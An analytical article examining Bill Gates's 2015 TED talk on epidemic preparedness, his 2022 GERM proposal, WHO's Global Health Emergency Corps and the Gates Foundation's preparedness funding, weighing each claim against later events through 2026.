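# Bill Gates's pandemic warnings: the 2015 TED talk and How to Prevent the Next Pandemic

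## The 2015 talk: what Gates claimed and how the claims held up

On 18 March 2015, Bill Gates spoke for about eight minutes at the TED conference and argued that the world had no way of stopping the next big epidemic. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, had become one of the world's largest private funders of health programmes. In 2000 he and Melinda French Gates founded what is now the Gates Foundation, a charity that pays for vaccines, drugs and disease control, much of it in poor countries. An epidemic is an outbreak of disease well above its usual level in a region, and a pandemic is an epidemic that has spread across many countries or the whole world. Most people who have watched the recording of the talk did so after COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019.

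### The Ebola epidemic

The largest Ebola epidemic on record, which struck Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone between 2014 and 2016, prompted the talk. People catch the virus by touching the sick or the bodies of the dead. The World Health Organization's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015) reports that officials in Guinea and their international partners took nearly three months to identify the virus, by which time it had already spread to both neighbouring countries. Doctors in the region had never managed a case, and there were only one or two doctors per 100,000 people. The epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is what Bill Gates had to say about epidemics*.

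WHO had little response capacity of its own. Gates told the audience that it had money to monitor epidemics but not to field medical teams or work out which treatments and tests to use (*Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*). WHO ran the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), through which institutions lend experts to an outbreak response, but Gates considered it badly short of staff and money. WHO's own account largely supports his claims. Its staff supervised the construction of treatment centres, which was new work for them, and many of the people it sent as coordinators ended up putting on protective suits and treating patients.

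### A virus rather than a war

Gates made his case that day on stage, in the *New York Times* opinion article *The Ebola Crisis Was Terrible. But Next Time Could Be Much Worse* (2015), and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* essay *The Next Epidemic* (2015). Most of the detail is in a longer version of *The Next Epidemic*.

Gates's central claim was that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war ("not missiles, but microbes"). This compared the two threats without estimating how likely such a catastrophe was. In his journal article, Gates went further and saw a "significant chance" of an epidemic of a disease much more infectious than Ebola within 20 years.

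COVID-19 arrived less than five years after the talk. Whether it killed more than 10 million people depends on the count. InsideHook's *Bill Gates Knew a Virus Like COVID Would Be Disastrous* (2022) put the toll at over 6 million in April 2022, roughly the number of deaths that governments had reported. But many countries tested few of the dying. WHO estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected from earlier years, for 2020 and 2021 alone. No war since 2015 has come near that toll. Still, one pandemic cannot establish that a virus was more likely than a war to kill so many people. A nuclear war could kill more people in a day, and we can infer little about the odds of one from the fact that none has happened so far.

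### Why Ebola stopped and a different virus might not

Gates gave three reasons why Ebola had not spread further. Health workers tracked down infected people and prevented more infections. The virus does not travel through the air, and most patients are bedridden by the time they are contagious. It also had not reached many urban areas, which he called "just luck".

The remark about cities does not fit the record. Two months earlier, WHO had reported that the capitals of all three countries were epicentres of intense transmission. Gates knew that the virus had reached cities. In the longer essay he recalled his "dreadful feeling" at the news, which eased only when he went through the case data with colleagues. Luck is also a poor explanation for Lagos, the Nigerian city that Ebola reached by air in July 2014. WHO's *One Year into the Ebola Epidemic* (2015) treats its containment there as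 a success story, and in his opinion article, which the World Economic Forum republished as *How to fight the next epidemic*, Gates credited polio workers whom Nigeria had reassigned to Ebola. That example supports his larger argument better than luck does, because trained staff already in place made the difference.

His point about biology was sound, but the usual measure of contagiousness doesn't capture it. Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Ezra Klein, who interviewed Gates for the news site Vox in May 2015, put it at about two for Ebola, four for SARS and 18 for measles, in an article that ILRI's *What keeps Bill Gates up at night?* quotes at length. The 1918 influenza also had a value of roughly two, and it killed tens of millions. It differs from Ebola in when and how people pass it on.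 People with Ebola infect relatives and nurses at the bedside, so isolating the sick works, whereas people with flu can infect strangers in a market or on a plane before feeling ill. The virus that causes COVID-19 spreads the same way as flu, so isolating people with symptoms was never enough to stop it.

### The simulation

To show what such a virus could do, Gates played a simulation of a 1918-type flu in the modern world, in which more than 30 million people died. Lashinsky (2015), in *Bill Gates on a global epidemic*, put the figure at 33.3 million in less than a year. The model came from the Institute for Disease Modeling, a research group that Gates named in his *Shattuck Lecture Innovation for Pandemics* (2018). According to Klein's article, Gates first paid for the model to help with polio eradication, then asked what it would predict for a disease like the Spanish flu. The main change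 since 1918 was travel. Gates's modellers found that about 50 times as many people now cross borders, and in their simulation the disease reached practically every urban centre within 60 days.

The time span varies between accounts. Klein and Route Fifty's *What Bill Gates Fears Most* (2018) both gave 250 days, while Gates said six months in the 2018 lecture. On stage he also left out what share of the infected die and what governments do in the meantime, the assumptions that matter most to such a total.

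Gates's figure lies at the top of the range from a separate model, which the risk modelling firm AIR Worldwide published for insurers in 2013. *Modeling a Modern Day Spanish Flu Pandemic* estimated 21 to 33 million deaths, using a reproduction number of 1.80 to 2.48. It assumed that modern medicine would reduce the death rate among patients to about 1 per cent, from 2 to 5 per cent in 1918, and that antiviral drugs would be available at once and vaccines after about six months. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* describes a much higher, earlier estimate by Christopher Murray's group.

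COVID-19 was slower and less deadly than the simulated flu. Reported deaths did not pass one million until late September 2020, about nine months after the first reports from Wuhan, with much of the world under restrictions for part of that time. The modellers were most wrong about who would die. AIR's analysts expected death rates to be lowest in developed countries, with between 188,000 and 337,000 deaths in the United States. Reported COVID-19 deaths there passed one million in 2022. COVID-19 is a different disease and kills mainly the old, so this is an imperfect test of their forecast. But Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was right to warn in an editorial on the Murray estimate that high incomes might protect rich countries less than the group predicted.

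### "We didn't have a system at all"

Gates argued in the talk that the problem with the Ebola response was the lack of a system, rather than a system that had worked badly. In the opinion article he wrote that "we hardly have a system at all", which is more accurate. GOARN existed, and so did the International Health Regulations, a set of rules that countries had adopted after the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, though few had met their commitments. The practical gaps he listed are harder to dispute. Case reports were sent on paper, test results took one to three days, and foreign health workers arrived over two or three months, when the affected countries needed them within days.

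Gates used NATO, the Western military alliance, as a model for a better system. It has full-time soldiers, reserves who can add to their numbers, and a mobile unit that can deploy fast. Its members hold exercises to check that their forces can share fuel, food, a language and radio frequencies, and Gates argued that nobody did the equivalent for disease.

The comparison has limits, and Gates acknowledged some of them in print. American and British forces could help against Ebola because the affected countries let them in and no other emergency needed them. In a severe epidemic, he wrote, governments might keep their troops and equipment at home, which would allow the disease to spread from its source to everyone. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, and foreign armies are least useful in that situation. Soldiers can also fight an enemy without winning over the local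 population, but health workers need its cooperation to control an epidemic. In Guinea, ministry of health data cited by WHO linked 60 per cent of cases to traditional burials, and frightened communities resisted the outsiders who came to change them. The longer essay includes respected community leaders alongside the incident managers and technical experts, but the talk leaves out the need for local support.

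Gates asked his audience for five things:

- Strong health systems in poor countries, because the clinic that vaccinates children is also the place where staff would first notice an outbreak.
- A medical reserve corps of trained people ready to leave at short notice, an idea he reworked in 2022 as a full-time team called GERM.
- A pairing of those medics with the military, for transport, logistics and security.
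- Regular "germ games", his name for exercises that rehearse an outbreak as a war game rehearses a war.
- Much more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests.

The journal essay makes seven recommendations, and those that were not in the TED talk are mostly about who is in charge. Gates wanted a global institution with enough authority and money to coordinate the work, and a way to make decisions quickly at a global level. This is the hardest part of the programme. Tom Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Klein that laboratories and field epidemiologists were affordable, but that the other requirement, "a government that works", was the difficult one.

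### What it would cost

Gates had no budget for his system but was "quite sure" that its cost would be modest compared with the harm an epidemic could do. He cited a World Bank estimate that a worldwide flu epidemic would reduce global wealth by $3 trillion. In the longer essay, he added his own rougher estimate of more than $7 trillion. Ebola was expected to cost the three West African countries 12 per cent of their annual output, and he applied that percentage to the whole world.

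Both numbers proved too low. Fast Company Middle East's *Bill Gates wants to create a global pandemic first response team* (2022) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of nearly $14 trillion for COVID-19. That is more than four times the earlier figure, though the methods differ.

Whether prevention is good value depends on how much of a pandemic's damage it averts. Klein's article puts basic public health infrastructure at around a dollar per person per year, or about $7 billion for the world in 2015. If a pandemic on the scale of 1918 comes once every 100 to 200 years, which is roughly what AIR's analysts found for the United States and Britain, a $3 trillion loss averages $15 to $30 billion a year. The spending then pays for itself only if it prevents between a quarter and a half of that loss. With a $14 trillion loss, it has to prevent only 5 to 10 per cent. This calculation is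 crude, because it puts no value on lives and a dollar per person would not cover a reserve corps or vaccine research. Still, Gates's conclusion looks safer with the cost of COVID-19 included than it did with the figure he used.

### Plasma, exercises and vaccines

Two of the talk's supporting claims were wrong. Gates said that responders could have taken blood from Ebola survivors and given the plasma, which contains antibodies, to other people, "but that was never tried". A trial of this treatment had begun in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, on 17 February 2015, a month before he spoke. *The Plasma Mobile, ‘A gift from heaven’* (Marí Sáez, Ronse and colleagues, 2020) reports that his own foundation supplied the equipment, a bus fitted with plasma-collection machines, at the end of 2014. It also notes that doctors tried survivors' blood or plasma in Sierra Leone and Liberia. In the longer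 essay, Gates correctly wrote that a few West African patients had received plasma by the end of 2014, too few to judge the effect.

The trial found no clear benefit from plasma, so there is little reason to regret the delay. *Evaluation of Convalescent Plasma for Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea* (van Griensven, Edwards and colleagues, 2016) compared 84 patients who received plasma with 418 whom the same centre had treated in the previous five months. In the plasma group, 31 per cent died, compared with 38 per cent of the others. After adjustment for age and the amount of virus in the blood, the difference shrank to 3 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, because the researchers did not assign patients at random and did not know how many antibodies each dose contained.

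The other error concerned exercises. Gates said that the last germ game in the United States was in 2001, and that the score so far was "germs one, people zero". He meant Dark Winter, a rehearsal of a smallpox attack. In the essay he had called it the last *serious* simulation, and that qualifier matters because other exercises followed. In 2003 the US government's TOPOFF 2 exercise included a mock release of plague in Chicago, and in 2005 senior figures from several countries rehearsed a smallpox attack in Atlantic Storm, a tabletop exercise in Washington. Exercises continued after the talk, including Clade X in 2018, in which a fictional pandemic killed 150 million people in its first year (NTI, 2018). A shortage of exercises was therefore not the main reason that the United States was unready in 2020.

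Gates was right about how quickly vaccines could be developed, but in the talk he named the wrong technology. The only breakthrough he mentioned was adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that can carry genes into the body. The technology that succeeded first in 2020 was messenger RNA, which gives cells the instructions for making a viral protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines that December. (The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines used adenoviruses, which despite the name are a different family.) In the longer essay, Gates singled out RNA and the work of Moderna and CureVac, mainly as a way of getting patients to produce their own antibodies. He thought it might take up to a decade of research before vaccines could be ready within a few months of an outbreak. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines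 came less than six years later, and were authorised about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

### Prediction or restatement

Epidemiologists already knew most of this. Bobashev, Cropper and colleagues had written in *Policy Response to Pandemic Influenza* that modern transport could quickly turn a flu outbreak into a pandemic. Murray's group and AIR's analysts had published death tolls at least as large as Gates's. Klein called a pandemic the most predictable disaster in human history, and Ron Klain, who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola, described to him a scenario much like Gates's, in which a disease spreads from people without visible symptoms, perhaps starting in a megacity.

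Gates thought flu was the known pathogen most likely to cause a big epidemic. He also allowed for a pathogen that nobody had seen before and gave SARS, a coronavirus disease, as his example, but he did not specifically predict a coronavirus. By the 2018 lecture, he considered an unknown pathogen the more likely threat.

The passages that look most like foresight are in the longer essay, which far fewer people have read. They describe three practical problems that were plain by the spring of 2020. Gates worried that democracies would be too slow to restrict travel and gatherings. He wanted someone to work out which supplies to stockpile, because masks and protective suits could run short. He expected digital media to spread confusion and panic faster than ever if there was no communications plan.

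### The audience

The press covered the talk at the time. KFF's *In 2 Op-Eds And TED Talk, Bill Gates Outlines Steps* (2015) lists reports by the BBC, The Hill and others. But when Gates returned to TED in April 2022, he said that 90 per cent of the talk's views had come "after it was too late". The total was above 36 million by then, so fewer than 4 million views came while governments could still have acted on the warning.

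From early 2020, many people on social media shared the talk as proof that Gates had planned the pandemic. Some claimed he wanted to profit from vaccines, others that he wanted to implant microchips. They also pointed to a pandemic exercise that his foundation had co-hosted in October 2019. *Plandemic*, a conspiracy film released on 4 May 2020, spread the broader idea of a planned pandemic to a huge audience before the main online platforms removed it. The talk is poor evidence for these claims. Gates modelled an influenza outbreak, named a vaccine technology that played no part in the first COVID-19 vaccines, and repeated a warning that specialists had been publishing for years.

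## The GERM team: the book's proposal and what WHO built

In May 2022, seven years after the talk, Gates published *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, a plan for the system he had said was missing. Its thesis, that outbreaks are inevitable but pandemics are optional, is a line Gates quotes from Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who worked on smallpox eradication (IAVI Report, 2022). People will keep catching new viruses, often from animals, but Gates believes a fast enough response can stop an outbreak before it spreads around the world. The book's central idea, according to a review in Foreign Policy (2022), is to do this with a global team that acts in the first weeks after a pathogen emerges.

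The rest of the book is mainly about tools. Gates wants vaccines that people can inhale or swallow, because these would need less refrigeration and so reach poor countries more easily. He also wants developers to work faster than they did in 2020 and treatments to reach patients sooner. According to getAbstract's summary, dexamethasone, a steroid that doctors began giving to COVID-19 patients in the summer of 2020, may have saved more than a million lives. As in 2015, he calls for more research on diagnostic tests and for stronger health systems. He rates masks highly and thinks closing schools probably did more harm than good.

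### What the team would do

Gates called the team GERM, short for Global Epidemic Response and Mobilization. In his blog post *Meet the GERM team* (2022), he described a permanent body of 3,000 full-time staff. Governments would fund it, at a cost of around $1 billion a year, and WHO would coordinate its work. Most members would work from national public health agencies, and the rest from WHO's regional offices and Geneva headquarters. Ideally, many would come from the countries where outbreaks are most likely.

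A response would have six steps:

1. Disease-monitoring experts look for possible outbreaks.
2. When they find one, GERM declares an outbreak.
3. GERM works with national governments and the World Bank to raise money quickly.
4. Product-development experts advise governments and companies on which drugs and vaccines to put first.
5. Modelling experts coordinate the work of modellers around the world.
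6. The team helps to plan and coordinate public measures, such as when to close borders and recommend masks.

Only the second step would give GERM a formal power. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general declares an international emergency, normally after consulting an expert committee. Gates did not explain in the post how a declaration by GERM would relate to the director-general's. The third step shows the limits of the $1 billion budget, which is for salaries, equipment, travel and other running costs. The team would have to ask for more money whenever it needed treatment centres or drugs.

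Gates thought the team's most important job was helping to run the germ games he had called for in 2015. In most countries, local health and military leaders would run the exercises, with GERM as adviser and reviewer. Some low-income countries would need outside help. The team would also write a preparedness checklist for governments, like the ones pilots follow before take-off.

Between outbreaks, members would work on diseases such as polio and malaria. They could, for example, help distribute oral polio vaccine in Nigeria. This work would keep their skills fresh and build relationships with communities whose trust they would need in an emergency. Gates modelled GERM loosely on existing polio teams, according to BioMed Central's *Bill Gates suggests sensible technical steps to prevent the next pandemic* (2022). Polio workers helped contain Ebola in Lagos, which is good evidence for this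 part of the design.

GERM would differ from GOARN mainly in having its own staff. The experts GOARN sends out belong to more than 390 institutions and have other jobs. Gates thought GOARN had too few staff and too little money to deal with every threat, and noted that it had no global mandate to do so. Its deployments can be small. In the Western Pacific, GOARN's partners had supported nine experts on six missions in 2026 by early September, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).

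### Whether it would pay for itself

A budget of $1 billion per year for 3,000 people is about $333,000 each, including equipment and travel. Gates called this "the best bargain you'll ever see" in The Spokesman-Review's *Bill Gates wants to help prevent next pandemic* (2022). Whether he is right depends on the cost of a pandemic and the yearly chance of one.

Fast Company Middle East cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of nearly $14 trillion for the cost of COVID-19. The reviewer in Foreign Policy gave the Fund's figure as $12.5 trillion through 2024, and WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025) gives a range of $10 to $15 trillion. The chance of a pandemic this deadly is harder to estimate. Since 1918, two fast-moving pandemics have each killed more than 10 million people: the influenza of that year and, by WHO's count of excess deaths, COVID-19. That is roughly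 one every 50 years, or 2 per cent a year, though two events are too few to give a reliable rate.

A 2 per cent chance of losing $14 trillion is an expected loss of $280 billion a year. GERM would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by about 0.36 per cent. Even if a pandemic costs only $10 trillion and comes once in 200 years, the expected loss is $50 billion a year, and GERM would break even by preventing 2 per cent of it.

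The calculation understates GERM's benefits by leaving out deaths, but it also omits the cost of the response itself. Closing borders is expensive, and a team that recommended it for outbreaks that were going to die out anyway could waste far more than its own budget. The threshold is also so low that many other uses of $1 billion would meet it, including vaccine research and better surveillance, so the calculation is not a reason to choose GERM over them.

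Above all, it leaves out whether any team can contain a virus that spreads before people feel ill. Health workers stopped SARS in 2003 largely by isolating the sick, which worked because patients were most contagious after their symptoms began. WHO's framework includes an imagined history in which officials who have rehearsed a SARS-like outbreak recognise COVID-19 in early January 2020 and act together to contain it. The framework acknowledges that spread before symptoms made the virus harder to control, and it offers a long delay as the fallback if containment failed. It also suggests that early action could have saved millions of lives and trillions of dollars. *Sovereignty, equity, solidarity* (Dowell, Schmachtel and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the same story but refers only to "potentially saving both lives and dollars".

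Delay is the more believable benefit. Scott Dowell, the WHO adviser who led the drafting of both documents, pointed out in CSIS's *WHO Senior Advisor Dr. Scott Dowell on the Global Health Emergency Corps* (2024) that the virus eventually overwhelmed even New Zealand. By then, however, the country had vaccinated many of its most vulnerable people. Delay could also justify the team's cost. A 1 per cent reduction in the cost of COVID-19 would have paid for GERM for 140 years, though governments would have had to follow the team's advice to achieve it.

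### Objections and replies

The reviewer for BioMed Central expected countries to resist interference from a global team. Gates's design makes GERM easier to accept, because most members would already work in national agencies and outsiders would come only when the team in the country asked for them. But it also makes GERM weaker in the most dangerous case, when a government hides an outbreak or plays it down, because staff inside a national agency would find it hard to contradict their own ministers.

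The same reviewer objected that WHO, which would manage the team, is underfunded. In Daily Maverick's *Preventing the next outbreak*, Gates answered that no global government exists to do the job instead, and that new capacity takes time to build. He also thought that only WHO could give the team credibility around the world. That is a good argument against a rival organisation, but it does not show that WHO could run a team of 3,000. Governments that have kept WHO short of money for years might also underfund GERM.

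Another concern was that GERM would duplicate existing work. The BioMed Central reviewer noted that Gates had overlooked ProMED, a long-running service that alerts its subscribers to outbreaks. GOARN and WHO's emergency medical teams already send people to outbreaks, and regional bodies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention do some of the same work. Gates replied that existing efforts depend largely on volunteers. This is true of GOARN's deployments, but it supports paying GOARN's experts as much as it supports creating a new body.

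Gates often compared GERM to a fire brigade. Publishers Weekly's review of *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* includes the comparison and notes that local governments in the United States spend $50 billion a year on fire services. The comparison works well as a case for funding and training a team before an emergency, but less well on the question of authority. Firefighters can enter a burning house without the owner's permission and bring their own water, whereas GERM would need an invitation and would have to raise money for supplies. Most American firefighters are also volunteers, so being full-time may matter less than being local and well drilled.

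Gates could afford to fund GERM himself. He offered only a little start-up money because he saw its legitimacy as the problem, according to The Star's *Bill Gates wants to prevent the next pandemic* (2022). A team that advises countries to close their borders needs to answer to governments, and one that Gates owned would have strengthened the suspicions of people who already thought he had planned the pandemic. But this left GERM dependent on governments that had other priorities. Gates expected the United States to contribute about $250 million a year and was sure that world leaders would pay, saying "We're just not that irrational." No government had set up GERM in that form by the end of 2026.

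### From GERM to the Global Health Emergency Corps

WHO instead created the Global Health Emergency Corps (GHEC), which it launched in May 2023. Dowell called GHEC "a direct offshoot" of the thinking of Gates, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus and many others. Tedros had made a stronger emergency workforce a priority when he took office in 2017, and privately called his idea a "pandemic army". By October 2022 he was publicly calling for a "rapidly deployable global health emergency corps" (Global Issues, *New WHO strategy aims to strengthen rapid response to health emergencies*, 2022). Gates and Tedros discussed the concept during the 2023 Munich Security Conference. Gates welcomed WHO's plan that March in an article described in Fortune's *Bill Gates says the world must create a fire department for pandemics* (2023).

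His foundation's influence continued after the launch. Dowell led the foundation's global health security work for ten years before joining WHO in November 2023 to set up GHEC. The foundation helped pay for the development of the 2025 framework, and one of its staff, Valerie Nkamgang Bemo, was in the group that designed it.

Yet GHEC is very different from GERM. After the launch, countries and existing networks told WHO they wanted national leadership, respect for sovereignty and a role for the bodies they already had. WHO now defines GHEC as the experts in every country who work on health emergencies, plus the system through which they coordinate, and says it is not "a separate entity or network". GHEC has three levels: a national emergency workforce, teams that can deploy at short notice, and leaders who know their counterparts abroad.

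| | GERM, as Gates proposed it | GHEC, as WHO has developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 people, paid to work full-time on outbreaks | National staff, some full-time and others on call from other jobs |
| Location | Mostly national agencies, with some staff at WHO | National ministries and agencies, with a coordinating unit at WHO |
| Powers | Declares outbreaks and advises governments | None over governments, which take part voluntarily |
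| Budget | About $1 billion a year from governments | Countries mostly pay for their own staff; wider funding was unsettled in 2024 |
| Drills | Advises on and reviews national exercises | WHO has run a multi-country exercise in 2025 and 2026 |

The largest loss from Gates's proposal is the standing team. Gates had told Dowell that people should not prepare for pandemics as a side job or as volunteers, but GHEC's on-call responders do much of their emergency work that way. GHEC does add a direct link to decision-makers. Dowell wanted each country to name the two to five experts its head of government would summon on the first day of a pandemic, so that these experts could get to know one another beforehand. Most countries could not name them. That was useful to learn, and GERM's 3,000 specialists would have faced the same problem when trying to get their advice to national leaders.

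### Mpox and the Polaris exercises

WHO first activated GHEC in October 2024, when 18 African countries had reported cases of mpox, a relative of smallpox. With a partner organisation, it assessed the emergency workforce in eight affected countries and identified 22 gaps, in areas such as epidemiology and infection prevention. By mid-October it had deployed 56 experts. Dowell and colleagues, many of whom work for WHO, judged the impact "modest", citing better coordination of deployments and a clearer picture of the gaps. GHEC's impact is also hard to separate from GOARN's, since some of the experts came from GOARN's member institutions.

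The first exercise, Polaris I, took place on 3 and 4 April 2025 and used a fictional virus from the same family as smallpox. More than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks took part, according to Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, with more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas and 25 partner agencies, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). Each country activated its own emergency structure, shared information with the others and practised sending out staff.

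These exercises are close to the germ games Gates wanted, and the second was larger than the first. They are weaker as evidence that GHEC works. Dowell and colleagues report that participants in Polaris I brought the fictional pandemic under control, but WHO designed the exercise to practise its own framework. An exercise also cannot show whether a government would share bad news or send its experts abroad when its own population was in danger.

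On 16 May 2026, WHO launched a strategy for GHEC at an event supported by the Gates Foundation and another charity, the Institute of Philanthropy. The target is to have 10 per cent of every country's health workforce organised, trained and ready for emergencies by 2030, according to WHO's *Building an emergency-ready health workforce by 2030* (2026). The world had about 65 million health workers in 2020, so the target would mean more than six million people, some 2,000 times as many as in GERM. Most of them would have far less training than Gates had in mind, and countries would have to provide most of the money.

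### The American withdrawal from WHO

In 2024, Dowell said it was "very important" for the US government to help lead GHEC from the beginning. Nikki Romanik, then deputy head of the White House pandemic office, joined the group that designed the framework. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. GHEC thus lost the support of the US government, which Gates had expected to pay a quarter of GERM's costs.

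The United States continued to help in outbreaks after the withdrawal. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that it funded the response to that year's Ebola epidemic at least as quickly as it had in earlier ones. But the government had abolished USAID, its foreign aid agency, and changed how it worked with international partners, and KFF said the consequences were unknown. This is a particular problem for GHEC, which has little money of its own to offer and depends on trust between officials in different countries.

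### The outbreaks of 2026

Two outbreaks soon tested the arrangements. The first was a cluster of hantavirus cases on the cruise ship MV Hondius, whose passengers and crew came from 23 countries. On 7 May, WHO (2026) reported eight cases and three deaths. The outbreak was over by early July, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026).

The second was far worse. On 15 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no vaccine. The next day, WHO declared an international emergency and launched the GHEC strategy. By 23 August, the country had recorded 5,584 cases and 2,680 deaths, according to WHO's regional office. The emergency was still going on in late November.

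WHO appears not to have formally activated GHEC for either outbreak. It coordinated the hantavirus response under the International Health Regulations, and the Ebola response followed a separate continental plan. Some of the staff GHEC is meant to connect did take part. WHO reported that Uganda sent 55 members of its emergency medical teams to two Congolese treatment centres, but under an agreement between the two governments.

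GERM might not have done much better against Ebola. Detection was slow, partly because early tests were negative. A timeline from the NITAG Resource Center (2026) shows that two siblings died in Ituri province in late April, and that neither a rapid test nor the national laboratory found an Ebola-type virus. On 5 May, social media reports of about 50 deaths in the town of Mongbwalu alerted investigators to the outbreak, and a response team set out a week later. Full-time monitors might have saved some of those days, and a local GERM member might have insisted on further tests.

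The Ebola response was also short of money. In mid-June, donors had delivered less than 10 per cent of what they had pledged, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). GERM would have had to ask the same donors. Joanne Liu, a physician who sat on the independent panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, praised WHO's quick declaration in *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*. But she wrote that the outbreak was continuing and listed problems that speed could not solve, including the lack of a vaccine, roads blocked by armed groups, and the loss of community trust after a treatment centre was set on fire.

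## What the Gates Foundation paid for, and whether the warning explains it

Gates left GERM to governments, but his foundation paid for other parts of the system he wanted. The foundation wrote that after the West African Ebola epidemic it "dramatically increased" its funding for preparedness, meaning the staff, plans, laboratories, stockpiles and practice that countries put in place before an outbreak. But in the same account, last revised in June 2022, it put its grants for epidemic preparedness and response at about $235 million over five years, not counting COVID-19. That is about $47 million a year, only about 1 per cent of the foundation's spending at the time.

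### The grants in order

Two months after the talk, Emory University (2015) announced up to $75 million from the foundation for a network called CHAMPS, whose sites in Africa and South Asia find out why children fall ill and die. The money was for the first three years, according to the United Nations' *BMGF Commits to Improving Health Data* (2015). The Gates Foundation (2015) said in its headline that the network would also "Help Prepare for the Next Epidemic". But child deaths were the priority, and Emory Public Health, the university's magazine, described epidemic work as something the network could switch to if a disease such as Ebola appeared.

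In January 2017 the foundation helped launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. It promised $100 million over five years, as Solomon reported in *Bill Gates Is Helping to Launch a Global Coalition to ‘Outsmart Epidemics’* (2017). Wellcome, a British medical research charity, promised the same amount, and CEPI started with a total of $460 million. At the launch, Gates repeated his claim that an epidemic was the most likely thing to cause 10 million excess deaths.

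On 18 October 2019 the foundation co-hosted Event 201, a tabletop exercise in New York, with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the World Economic Forum. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health talked through a fictional coronavirus pandemic that began on Brazilian pig farms and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The choice of virus required no inside knowledge, since SARS and MERS are both coronavirus diseases. The exercise fell short of the drills Gates had described in 2015 because nobody had to move staff or supplies.

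The Gates Foundation committed far more money in response to COVID-19 than in response to Gates's warning. Its *Funding commitments to fight COVID-19* shows that only $770 million of the total of about $2 billion was new funding. Another $315 million came from existing programmes. The rest, up to $920 million, was loans, guarantees and similar financing, much of which the foundation could expect to get back. Even so, the new funding alone was more than three times what the foundation had given for preparedness in five years.

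In January 2022 the Gates Foundation (2022) pledged another $150 million to CEPI, and Wellcome again matched it. That May, the Gates Foundation (2022) promised up to $125 million to help end the acute phase of COVID-19 and prepare for future pandemics, through better surveillance, stronger health systems and vaccine factories in poorer countries. The same year it gave $15 million, a tenth of its January pledge to CEPI, to the World Bank-hosted Pandemic Fund, which makes grants to poorer countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

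The foundation also joined a $100 million programme that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) launched in October 2020 to help African laboratories read the genomes of viruses. The Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* credits the discovery of the Beta and Omicron variants of COVID-19 to African partners who had built sequencing networks. The foundation can claim only part of the credit, because the South African government also funded the scientists who identified Beta.

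In June 2025 the foundation made its largest recent commitment relevant to epidemics, $1.6 billion for Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries (Gavi's *World leaders recommit to immunisation amid global funding shortfall*). Most of Gavi's work is routine childhood vaccination, but it also keeps emergency vaccine stockpiles, including one for Ebola. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation (2026) committed an initial $15 million to the response to the new Ebola outbreak, split equally between Africa CDC, WHO's African office and WHO headquarters.

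### How CEPI works

Drug companies have little reason to develop vaccines for diseases such as Nipah, Lassa fever and MERS. Outbreaks are hard to predict, many of the people at risk are poor, and a company that finishes a vaccine may never sell enough to recover its costs. CEPI pays for laboratory work and early trials so that when an outbreak begins, researchers already have a candidate vaccine whose safety they have tested. It also pays for platforms, which are methods that developers can reuse for a new virus by swapping in one of its genes.

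The Oxford COVID-19 vaccine is the best-known case. In 2018 CEPI agreed to spend up to $19 million on vaccines against MERS, Lassa and Nipah from the University of Oxford and the drug company Janssen. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, the Oxford team put a gene from it into the weakened chimpanzee adenovirus they had been using for MERS. Human trials began in April, and British regulators authorised the vaccine on 30 December. CEPI deserves some credit for the speed, but Oxford had worked on the adenovirus for years and the British government had paid for earlier research on MERS.

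The Gates Foundation then paid for mass production. It helped arrange a deal that let the Serum Institute of India make the vaccine, which Oxford was by then developing with AstraZeneca. In August 2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the foundation gave Gavi $150 million in at-risk funding to expand Serum's capacity, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Gates Foundation commits $150m to make COVID-19 vaccines for $3 a dose* (2020). The foundation would have lost money if the trials had failed. The trials succeeded, and Serum's version became the most widely used COVID-19 vaccine in India.

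### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 G7 leaders backed the 100 Days Mission, a target of making tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months. Scientists cannot do all the work in 100 days, so the plan depends on doing most of it beforehand. For each dangerous family of viruses, developers would take a prototype vaccine through early trials, while regulators agreed on the evidence they would need and manufacturers kept factories ready. In an emergency, developers would only have to adapt the prototype.

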